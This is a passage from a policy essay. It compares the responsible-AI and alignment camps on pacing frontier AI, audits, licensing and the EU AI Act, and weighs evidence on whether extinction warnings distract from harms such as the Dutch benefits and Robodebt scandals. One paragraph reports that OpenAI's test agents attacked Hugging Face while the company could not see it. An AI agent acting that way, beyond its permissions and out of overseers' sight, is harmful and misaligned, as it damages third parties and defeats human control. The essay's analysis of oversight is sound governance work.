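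In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments an AI company could make for the safety of its model: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would prevent one, that it would behave well even without them, or that a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. The first argument becomes harder to make as models become more capable. The arguments from controls and good behaviour are also in doubt. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

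A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. Dignum could use this example, because a safety case protects people only if some institution reads it sceptically and can reject it.

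Alignment researchers also want governments to be able to slow or stop AI development. American officials have already used something like this power. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to restrict access to one of its models and delay its full release. But export controls govern who may have a technology, so they are a poor tool for deciding whether a company should train a model.

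### The pacing letter and Dignum's reply

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 wanted American help because, they wrote, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Such tools might include ways to check that a rival has slowed down.

The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that no single company or country can pace this research alone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) strongly endorsed their request for coordination and took the letter as proof that many employees expect automated AI research to speed up soon and are terrified of what might follow.

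In her reply, "Pacing is not direction", Dignum objects that slowing AI development does not change where it is heading. She begins by observing that the signatories include chief executives and chief scientists of the leading companies. Some of the people asking for a way to control the pace therefore also choose the direction, which fits her complaint that a very small group decides what to build.

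Dignum is right that the letter's request concerns only speed. If she means this as a reason to reject the request, it is a weak one, because parliaments can hardly redirect a technology that changes faster than they can pass laws. A method for verifying that a company has stopped training a model would also help a regulator enforce a ban on a harmful one. Dignum could answer that extra time gives nobody outside the companies a vote on how to use it.

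### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay sets out a more detailed programme. Each leading company would admit a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and give them much the same access as employees. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. The evaluators would check the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this step at once, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that his company would follow.

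Amodei next proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government help because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The last step is agreement with authoritarian states, especially China. He thinks governments could most easily agree to ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to limit how fast AI improves itself would be harder still.

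He says a slowdown is worthwhile only if companies use the time well. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities as better day-to-day operations, alignment, better tests, and interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model). He also suggests checkpoints at which a model that reaches a certain level of ability can't advance until there is evidence that it is safe, a requirement close to a safety case. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

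Dignum seems to have published nothing about these steps, but her argument raises questions about them. Bank supervisors work for the state, which can fine a bank or close it, whereas METR's evaluators are inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. Amodei partly accepts this point, since he wants governments to require the same of other companies.

Her criticism applies more strongly to the agreement between companies. Rivals who agree among themselves to slow down look like a cartel, even if they mean well, and nobody in the negotiations represents the people affected. US Vice President JD Vance was suspicious for similar reasons. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* quotes him calling the companies' request for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse". The article also notes that none of the companies had named a model that it would delay.

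### From a voluntary accord to a law

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to an Associated Press report that month, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

Dignum does not seem to have commented on the accord either, but seventeen days earlier she had warned in the title of an essay against "handing companies control without accountability". The accord closely fits that description, because an auditor can ask a company for an explanation but the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores the auditor.

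By the end of November, Amodei had come close to her view. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he thinks self-regulation is not enough, because one company that breaks the rules could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. Anthropic had already proposed a law on testing models in June, alongside Amodei's essay on policy. The November version would apply only to the leading companies and would be much stricter:

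- Companies would assess the risks of a model when they start to train it or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models and could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every leading company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
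- An agency would set thresholds of ability that a model could not pass without matching safeguards.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, writes that the testing rules and the thresholds together come close to a licence to train. He adds that Amodei would let American states set stricter rules and would not let compliance protect companies from lawsuits. OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day that also called for shared limits on AI's abilities, but they did not say who would enforce them.

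Anthropic's limits on itself are much milder than the law its chief executive wants. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026) was scornful in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei to a man driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing down to 50. After the November essay he changed the proposed speed to 85, and he says the driver needs to stop.

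Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that once self-improvement takes off there will be six more generations of Anthropic's models before AI reaches the level he fears. Anthropic's own rule of waiting 14 days per generation would then add 84 days in total. The proposed law's wait of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, which might be roughly the time Amodei asked for. Both delays would be shorter if people and older models continued the research during each wait.

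In the same November essay, Amodei calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and its benefits are great. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doesn't believe that Anthropic's best practice will be adequate for superintelligence. People who fear the same catastrophe therefore disagree sharply about the most important remedy.

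### The case for shared institutions

Several writers think the two programmes need the same institutions, and Dobbe has the most practical version of this idea. His 2022 work on AI and system safety draws on Leveson, who treats safety as a problem of control. In her account, anyone who controls a process needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the process, and an adequate understanding of how it works. This applies to a regulator supervising an airline as well as to a pilot flying an aircraft.

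The four conditions fit both sides' favourite cases. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time during their attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but it could not see what was happening. According to its technical report of August 2026, the company found only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. In the Dutch benefits scandal, parents told officials for years that the accusations were wrong, but the officials did not treat their objections as evidence of a fault. A working appeals system would have done for the tax administration what monitoring does for an AI laboratory.

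Dobbe used this approach in 2025 to criticise the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired. He thought it treated safety too technically, but noted that it recommends methods from system safety. So the two men at least agree on a body of engineering that both could use.

Leveson's view that "blame is the enemy of safety" is awkward for the responsible-AI school. She holds that people who fear punishment hide what went wrong. Aviation deals with this by having accident investigators find the causes without assigning blame and leaving liability to the courts. Dignum's programme would probably need the same separation.

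The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, argued in *Science* in 2023 that only a sociotechnical approach can limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI. They also argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count. A few weeks earlier, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan had called for institutions that reduce existing risks and leave society in a good position to deal with new ones. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wants extremely powerful systems at all. Häggström would welcome that question but would not want to wait for a vote before acting.

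Henrik Skaug Sætra, a Norwegian political scientist, and John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of law, examined why this cooperation is so hard in a 2023 paper on short-term and long-term risks. They separated assessing a particular risk from the politics of risk. Vance's remark about the Trojan horse concerns the politics. Companies may well profit from talking about biological weapons, but that isn't evidence of whether their models make such weapons easier to build. Sætra and Danaher warned that if people keep confusing assessment with politics, nobody will manage either short-term or long-term risks.

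The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether the two kinds of risk are separate. She contrasts a "decisive" existential risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken a society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

A hypothetical example shows how this could work. Suppose a country survives a severe crisis as long as its banks, emergency services or press keep working. If each has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If years of automated fraud, cyberattacks and fabricated news raise each chance to 20 per cent, all three fail together one time in 125. That is 8,000 times as likely, even though no single harm looked existential.

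Kasirzadeh's account gives the responsible-AI school a reason to care about existential risk, and alignment researchers a reason to care about fraud. But countries have recovered from terrible collapses, so it is hard to show that the collapse she describes would be permanent. Addressing the risks she describes also wouldn't make a decisive catastrophe any less likely, because a country with excellent courts and banks could still build a machine that it can't stop.

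Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, say that the two camps are largely stereotypes. The camps overlap, people within each disagree with one another, and many views fit neither. Bristow and colleagues find plenty of common ground, including support for many of the same policies and concern about competition between companies. They also fear that choices made now will be difficult to reverse. But they admit that the two sides differ over how likely AI agents are to become uncontrollable, which affects each side's views on urgency, money and which rules would be proportionate.

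They also value "surprising validators", people whose support for an idea surprises their own side. A chief executive who asks for an agency that could block his own training runs may be one, if people believe him.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) offers a weaker version of the joint programme. It puts urgent harms first, but expects work on today's misaligned systems to help with later dangers. It also assumed there was plenty of time, because no AI agent was close to doing research as well as an ordinary human technician. That assumption now looks doubtful, since The Straits Times reports a November 2026 METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

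### Six measures

The table compares the measures that governments discuss most. Its entries describe the usual position on each side, and individuals differ.

| Measure | Responsible-AI school | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | For, to find out whom a system harms | For, to find dangerous abilities or hidden goals before release |
| Incident reporting | For, so that victims and regulators can see who decided what | For, as an early warning, including from models still in testing |
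| Liability | For, as the main way to make deployers careful | Mostly for, but they think it comes too late for a catastrophe |
| Licensing | For risky uses, such as policing or benefits | Many want permission before a company trains or releases a very capable model |
| Pauses | For a particular system that does harm, while Dignum objects that pace alone settles nothing about purpose | Divided, with Häggström for a stop and Amodei for conditional blocks |
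| Bans on uses | For, where a use violates people's rights | For, where a use could cause mass death |

The two sides could agree now on audits and incident reporting, and the AI Act already combines their concerns. It regulates uses of AI and also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. The code of practice for those developers lists loss of control among the risks they should assess, and Bengio helped lead the drafting.

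Liability is compatible with both programmes, but it can discourage incident reporting, since a company that reports an accident gives evidence to people who want to sue it. The American aviation regulator partly solves this problem by usually waiving the penalty for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. The responsible-AI school might find it hard to offer AI companies the same leniency.

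The two sides conflict over licensing because they disagree about what should trigger the law. The responsible-AI school would regulate systems by their use, while alignment researchers would regulate models by their capabilities. Each rule misses the other side's best example. Amodei's law covers only the leading AI companies, so it would not have applied to the software in the Dutch benefits scandal. A law about uses would have done little about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

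A government could adopt both triggers, as the EU has done. But Howard, who helped write the appeal for shared institutions, argued later in 2023 that licensing models would concentrate power in a few companies. Dignum, who worries about unaccountable companies, has reason to share his concern even if licensing makes the models safer.

The conflict over pauses is harder to settle, because a government can audit both a benefits office and an AI laboratory, but it can't both stop the development of more capable models and allow it under good supervision. Dignum thinks accountable institutions can govern what companies build. Häggström thinks no institution is ready for what the companies are trying to build, and more inspectors would not change his mind unless they had the power to stop development.

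## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

The responsible-AI school could support every measure it shares with alignment researchers and still make the distraction argument, which is that warnings of extinction do damage by drawing attention and resources away from present harms. Newspapers have limited space, foundations have limited money and parliaments have limited time. If a possible catastrophe takes up more of these, less may be left for people whom existing systems have already hurt.

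### The argument at full strength

In her September essay, Dignum lists harms for which she thinks there is already evidence, including workers who lose their jobs without any support and public bodies that can no longer check the systems they use. She thinks the media find these harms less interesting because they are less sensational, and writes that they are "precisely what the armageddon narrative pushes off the front page". Walraven (2026) makes the same complaint in *Doemdenkbeelden domineren niet zomaar AI-debat*, a Belgian analysis published in November after two months of alarming headlines.

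Editors' preference for dramatic stories doesn't explain why careful people outside journalism would neglect present harms. Michele Loi, Müller and Spielkamp offered an explanation in AlgorithmWatch's September 2025 position paper. They mainly criticize longtermism, the view that an action's effects on the far future should dominate decisions about what to do now.

Suppose a foundation can either pay lawyers to clear 5,000 wrongly accused families or pay for research that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About eight billion people are alive, so on average the research saves 8,000 lives. If the foundation also counts a trillion people who might be born later, the figure rises to a million, and legal aid will almost never rank higher.

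The AlgorithmWatch paper makes two objections to this kind of calculation. First, people can check the odds on a coin by tossing it, but the one-in-a-million figure is somebody's judgement about an event that has never happened. Second, taking a family's home on a false accusation violates the family's rights, and a benefit to somebody else does not cancel that violation. Loi and his colleagues conclude that the two sides can't have a real dialogue while one framework "is designed to override the other".

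Critics also argue that AI companies have a commercial motive for warning about superintelligence. A company loses little by doing so, since either the technology stays under control and the profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. Meanwhile the company can pay for safety research, look responsible and avoid questions about whether its chatbot manipulates lonely users.

In this form, the argument holds even if everyone who warns of extinction is sincere. Extinction makes a better story than a letter about someone's benefits, it counts for more in the calculations of some rich donors, and warnings about it cost companies less than rules on the products they already sell. Because the argument doesn't assume bad faith, it is stronger than the version some critics put forward in 2023, in which companies raised the alarm on purpose to distract people.

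However, the objection to longtermism does not apply to many alignment researchers. Häggström still accepts the argument about future generations but has lost his enthusiasm for using it in public, because he thinks AI may kill people who are alive now. In the example, the research still saves 8,000 lives if the foundation counts only people alive now. The objection to the one-in-a-million figure still applies, and it is the stronger of the two.

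### Three scandals

Dignum gives each of her three scandals only a sentence, but the details matter for the distraction argument.

For more than ten years, the Dutch tax administration accused parents of cheating on childcare benefits. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead it to demand the whole benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. Early estimates counted about 26,000 parents, and the government has since recognised many more. From 2013 a model scored applications for risk, and lacking Dutch nationality raised the score. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the officials who reviewed high-scoring files received no explanation of the scores.

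Dignum writes that an automated risk system accused the families, but officials also investigated childcare agencies and treated every parent who used a suspect agency as a suspect. Parliament had passed the strict repayment law, ministers defended it, and the highest administrative court upheld the strict reading until 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed all of them for what it called an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

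Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, divided a person's yearly income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, lost her job and then claimed benefits, correctly reporting no income. The system would calculate that she had earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and send her a bill. She would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from an employer that no longer existed.

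The government claimed at least 1.7 billion dollars in this way from about 433,000 people. Officials had used averaging before but had usually checked the result with employers. The new scheme dropped most of these checks. Departmental lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful without new legislation, but the cabinet approved the scheme without hearing this advice. In 2023 a Royal Commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and linked it to suicides.

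In 1999 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office made the sub-postmaster who ran it pay the difference, and it prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could cause the shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely. English courts had presumed that computers work properly unless somebody shows otherwise, which sub-postmasters could hardly do without access to the system. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

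None of these cases involved advanced AI. The Dutch model was fairly simple, Robodebt could have run on a spreadsheet, and Horizon did bookkeeping. Dignum's point is that even simple software can ruin people when nobody has to justify its output. But because the software was so simple, rules about AI might not have helped. The European Union's AI Act leaves out software that only carries out rules people wrote, so Robodebt and Horizon would probably fall outside it. Alignment researchers can add that the cases are not evidence of what a much more capable system would do.

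The distraction argument does not easily explain the three scandals, which all began long before 2023, at a time when few ministers had heard anyone warn about extinction. Victims waited because officials trusted the software, courts trusted the officials, and departments kept quiet about what their own experts had told them. A critic could reply that institutions that already neglect such people will neglect them more if they are distracted.

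Britain provides a small test of that reply. At the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, extinction was receiving more official attention than ever. Two months later ITV broadcast a drama about the sub-postmasters, and within about ten days Sunak promised a law to clear them. Alarm about AI had evidently not used up the public's sympathy or the prime minister's time. But it took a television drama to get a law, more than four years after the High Court's judgment.

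### Four claims and two models of attention

The distraction argument combines four claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. Talk of extinction may make the public care less about present harms, take money from people who work on them, lead to fewer laws against them, or give more power to the companies that issue the warnings.

Häggström describes two ways attention might work. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 20 on extinction and 80 on present harms. Then a researcher resigns, and the number on extinction rises to 50. If the total stays at 100, the number on present harms falls to 50. But the resignation may also make editors more interested in AI generally. If the total rises to 150, present harms get 100 articles, up from 80. Coverage of present harms increases whenever the total grows by more than coverage of extinction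 does.

Häggström writes that the pool of attention need not be fixed, and that whether it is remains an unsettled empirical question. Talk of extinction could also draw attention from subjects unrelated to AI. Some critics have worried that it draws attention from climate change or pandemics, in which case people who work on biased algorithms would lose none.

Swoboda and colleagues find the distraction argument largely unsupported. They break it into two premises. The first is that, because of talk about existential risk, hype and investment grow, executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians legislate for the future. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

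For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT's release explains both the investment and the new fears, so the two would have risen together even if neither caused the other. They also doubt that attention is always zero-sum, though they concede some trade-offs. Removing racist material from training data, for instance, may reduce bias without making extinction any less likely.

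### Public concern

Researchers have tested the claim about public concern much better than the other three. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Each person in one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about present harms, such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the news items would differ only in subject.

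Participants then rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and present harms as more likely, but they rated the two about equal in impact. The headlines about catastrophe raised, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, participants' belief that AI could cause one. The table shows how the same headlines affected views about present harms.

| Question about present harms | First experiment to ask it | Repeat in June 2024 |
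|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious would they be? (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of these changes are small. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all 69 were false, three or four would still look true on average at the usual 5 per cent threshold. After a correction for the number of tests, only the rise of 0.18 in the first row is clearly more than chance, and it goes against the distraction argument.

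The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for the argument, and it narrowly misses the usual significance threshold after the correction. The repeat did not reproduce the fall, despite having more participants. The range of effects compatible with the repeat, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. So a large loss of concern looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

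The paper's title is therefore stronger than its results, which the paper describes more cautiously as no consistent evidence of distraction. Some readers on the safety side have gone further than the title, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the study that the claim about distraction "simply is not true".

Friedrich's survey experiment with students, summarised in BlueDot's *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*, supports the same conclusion. Students who had just been prompted to think about AI safety gave more support to solving problems of AI ethics, and those who worried more about one also tended to worry more about the other. These results fit Häggström's second model, in which interest in one danger increases interest in the others.

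The material in the 2024 experiments was only mildly alarming. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes the effect of a more alarming talk, given at Harvard in March 2026 by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the book about superintelligence. The audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but these people had chosen to attend, and the researchers asked them about existential risk, not about present harms such as wrongful debts. Fear of extinction has also spread since 2024. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* quotes the data scientist David Shor's finding that 64 per cent of American voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

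### What surveys cannot show

Dignum's complaint is about what newspapers print, whereas Hoes and Gilardi chose what their participants read. The best test of her complaint would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about a benefits scandal instead. The control group read nothing, so the effects in the table don't measure what readers lose when one story replaces another.

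Survey respondents can also worry about everything at once, but a legislature has limited time. Suppose a parliamentary committee has 20 hearing days left before an election. After the September headlines, it gives eight of them to superintelligence and drops an inquiry into benefits software. If members and voters were still as worried about the software as before, a survey would show no distraction, even though the families affected by the software had lost their inquiry.

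*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, treats the Hoes and Gilardi result as evidence that talk of extinction does not simply distract individuals from present harms. It leaves open how such talk affects agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an opposing argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential programmes for governing AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

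Better evidence would come from records of what institutions do. Researchers could count committee hearings and news articles before and after a sudden event such as Coxon's resignation. They could also look at official documents. *Worldwide AI ethics* reviewed 200 sets of guidelines and sorted them by whether they mainly concerned current problems, hypothetical future ones or both. Repeating this every year would show whether the balance is changing, though not why.

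### Money

In 2023, Erich Grunewald compiled the widest collection of evidence on institutions, which both Häggström and Swoboda and colleagues rely on. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk side. He looked at what had happened since concern about extinction took off that spring, using new policies, internet searches, Twitter followers, funding, and a comparison with environmentalism.

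Grunewald found that searches for well-known critics such as Timnit Gebru, and for organisations that study present harms, mostly held steady or rose. In a statistical model, more interest in extinction was associated with slightly less interest in copyright (0.3 standard deviations) and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign against biased software (also 0.3). For most subjects the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The leading critics also gained followers faster. Grunewald admitted that his model left out other causes. One was ChatGPT, which had made everything about AI more popular.

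As evidence on funding, he cites major grants that the Algorithmic Justice League and two similar organisations received from the Ford or MacArthur foundations in 2023. In November of that year, ten American philanthropies promised more than 200 million dollars for work on present harms, without saying over what period. In 2025 a group of ten that included both foundations promised 500 million dollars over five years, so the funding has not stopped.

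The AlgorithmWatch paper points to funding as evidence on the other side. According to a 2023 funding overview, Open Philanthropy, the largest donor to work on catastrophic risks from AI, had given 336 million dollars to AI safety research. Public money has also favoured the most advanced models. In 2023 the British government announced 100 million pounds for a taskforce on them (later its AI Safety Institute) and 31 million pounds for a university programme on responsible AI.

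These totals show that work on advanced models is well funded, but that funding is a distraction only if the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. Open Philanthropy's donors had cared about extinction for years and might otherwise have given the money to malaria research or animal welfare. Ford and MacArthur kept funding the kind of work that Dignum values. The British comparison is stronger support for her view because one treasury funded both programmes, though nobody has shown that the smaller programme would have received more without the larger one.

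The split in funding can matter even if no money was diverted from work on present harms. A young researcher who could study either software that administers benefits or deceptive models will notice which field has more jobs. The funding totals don't measure these career choices, which may be where a distraction would show up first.

### Law

Grunewald's best evidence against crowding out in law was the executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four roundtables on risks were about subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald thought this was some evidence of crowding out, but weaker than the order, since a global summit will naturally discuss global risks.

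*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. A year later he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risks, so both kinds of law have advanced there.

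Since 2023 protection against present harms has weakened in some places, but for reasons other than talk of extinction. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 as a burden on innovation. The next month the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The British case is closer to the distraction argument, because a public body gave up one kind of harm to concentrate on another, but the government was turning towards national security and crime and was also playing down the word "safety".

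### The European guidelines

European law is the most useful case because the responsible-AI school helped to shape it and the texts show what changed. The European Commission's expert group on AI, which included Dignum, published draft ethics guidelines in December 2018. The draft had a passage on longer-term concerns, such as artificial consciousness and a general AI that improves itself without supervision. It described these as possibly very unlikely but capable of great harm, and recommended spending resources on reducing the uncertainty.

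The final version of April 2019 kept the heading but weakened the passage. It moved the examples to a footnote, which added that many people consider them unrealistic. It also replaced the recommendation about resources with a call for regular assessments. Extinction talk did not dominate this document, whose requirements concerned matters such as privacy and fairness.

An account by Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, suggests that its industry members did have influence. He said that he and a colleague had drafted a list of things Europe should never allow, and that the industry members insisted on removing the term "red lines". The list included scoring citizens, which is a present danger, and using AI that people can no longer understand and control, which is what alignment researchers fear. If he is right, both sides lost to the industry members.

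### The AI Act's timetable

The order in which the AI Act takes effect looks like the strongest evidence of distraction in law. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2026, while the European Union has postponed the duties that would apply to a system like the invented fraud model.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring |
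| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Commission can fine developers who breach those duties |
| December 2026 | Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material |
| December 2027 (before the delay, August 2026) | Duties on high-risk uses, such as benefits, hiring and policing |
| August 2028 (before the delay, August 2027) | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

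A family wrongly accused because of a risk model in 2026 will therefore wait 16 months longer for the law's protection, while OpenAI and Anthropic already have to assess whether their largest models could escape human control. Supporters of the distraction argument can cite this contrast as a strong example.

The timetable is less clear evidence on a closer look. The bans came first, and they deal with present harms. Most duties on general-purpose models also have nothing to do with extinction. Every developer has to document its model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, while only the developers of the most powerful models have to test for large-scale dangers. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law that postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, also added bans on intimate imagery and child abuse material.

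When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it noted that the technical standards for compliance were late and that many member states had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Dozens of large European companies had asked for a pause that summer, complaining about costs and complexity, and the Commission was trying to reduce the cost of regulation in general. No official or critic seems to have attributed the delay to talk of extinction.

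These reasons don't refute a subtler version of the charge. The duties on general-purpose models did not have to wait for technical standards, because Bengio and other independent experts had drafted the code of practice in less than a year. The committees writing the standards for high-risk uses had started earlier and still hadn't finished. A defender of the distraction argument could reasonably ask whether famous scientists and officials would have worked as hard on a standard for benefits software. But a code for a few companies is also much easier to write than a standard for hospitals, employers and police forces in 27 countries.

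### Power for the companies that give the warnings

The remaining claim is that fear of extinction strengthens the companies that warn about it. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes how this could work, complaining that interviewers accepted the estimates of Coxon and Hubinger almost without question, assuming that people who make a technology must know best. The linguist Emily Bender has similarly complained that the news treats industry insiders as experts and puts their critics in a "sceptics box". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, says Anthropic uses fear to obtain regulations that will protect it from competitors.

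Swoboda and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little evidence for this claim. They pointed out that executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by playing risks down. OpenAI whistleblowers complained in 2024 that the company's agreements stopped them from warning regulators, which would be odd if the company profited from such warnings. Frightening people is also a dangerous strategy for a company, because frightened voters ask for immediate regulation.

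Events in September 2026 fit the claim better than any that Swoboda and colleagues could consider. Three weeks after Coxon's resignation, the companies signed the White House accord. In Walraven's dry summary, an insider predicts the apocalypse, chief executives call for a slower race, and the same executives visit the president and reach vague agreements about regulating themselves. That comes close to the second effect that Swoboda and colleagues examined and doubted.

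It is still hard to say that the fear gave the companies this power. Trump had opposed binding rules before the resignation, so he would probably have preferred a voluntary accord anyway. Some of the companies have also asked for stricter rules than they got. Amodei, for example, now wants a law that could block his own models. Critics accuse the companies of using fear both to avoid regulation and to obtain it. Different companies may do each, but a critic has to say which accusation each piece of evidence supports.

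The AlgorithmWatch paper gives a more specific example of influence. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. Their forums ended in May 2024 with a plan that asked for at least 32 billion dollars a year for AI research and development. The placement shows that donors worried about extinction had access to lawmakers. But those donors are not best known for wanting a large increase in AI spending, and such an increase suits AI companies whether or not anybody fears extinction.

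### When a shift of attention would be right

Even if talk of extinction does draw attention from present harms, that might not be a mistake. When a train crashes, a hospital moves nurses from the skin clinic to the emergency department, and patients with painful eczema wait longer. The move is reasonable unless the crash was only a rumour. Whether the shift in attention to extinction is a mistake likewise depends partly on whether the risk is real.

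Häggström therefore thinks it may matter more whether existential risk is real than whether it takes attention from other things, and Grunewald reached the same conclusion. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, applies the familiar risk-management rule that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Loi and his colleagues would accept the rule for dangers whose likelihood can be estimated, but would ask how anybody knows whether this is one of them.

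Häggström complains that AI ethicists want talk of existential risk to stop, and adds that alignment researchers seldom ask anyone to stop working on bias. But people can dismiss a concern without asking others to stop working on it. In 2023 CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton why he had not spoken up when Google fired Timnit Gebru, who had warned about harms such as bias. He answered that her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

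In *AI's future worries us. So does AI's present* (The Boston Globe, 2023), research fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction, criticised Hinton's answer. They agreed with him about the future danger but thought people should avoid such comparisons, because playing down present harms helps only the companies. They thought both dangers arise because companies have an incentive to put their own interests first.

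Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four ways the two camps deal with such tensions: attacking each other, ignoring each other, working side by side without mixing, and looking for problems that both need to solve. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the last. The research fellows were already attempting it, and Hinton could have done the same without weakening his own argument, by saying that Google was wrong to dismiss Gebru and that he also feared something worse.

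## Who is responsible for behaviour that nobody chose

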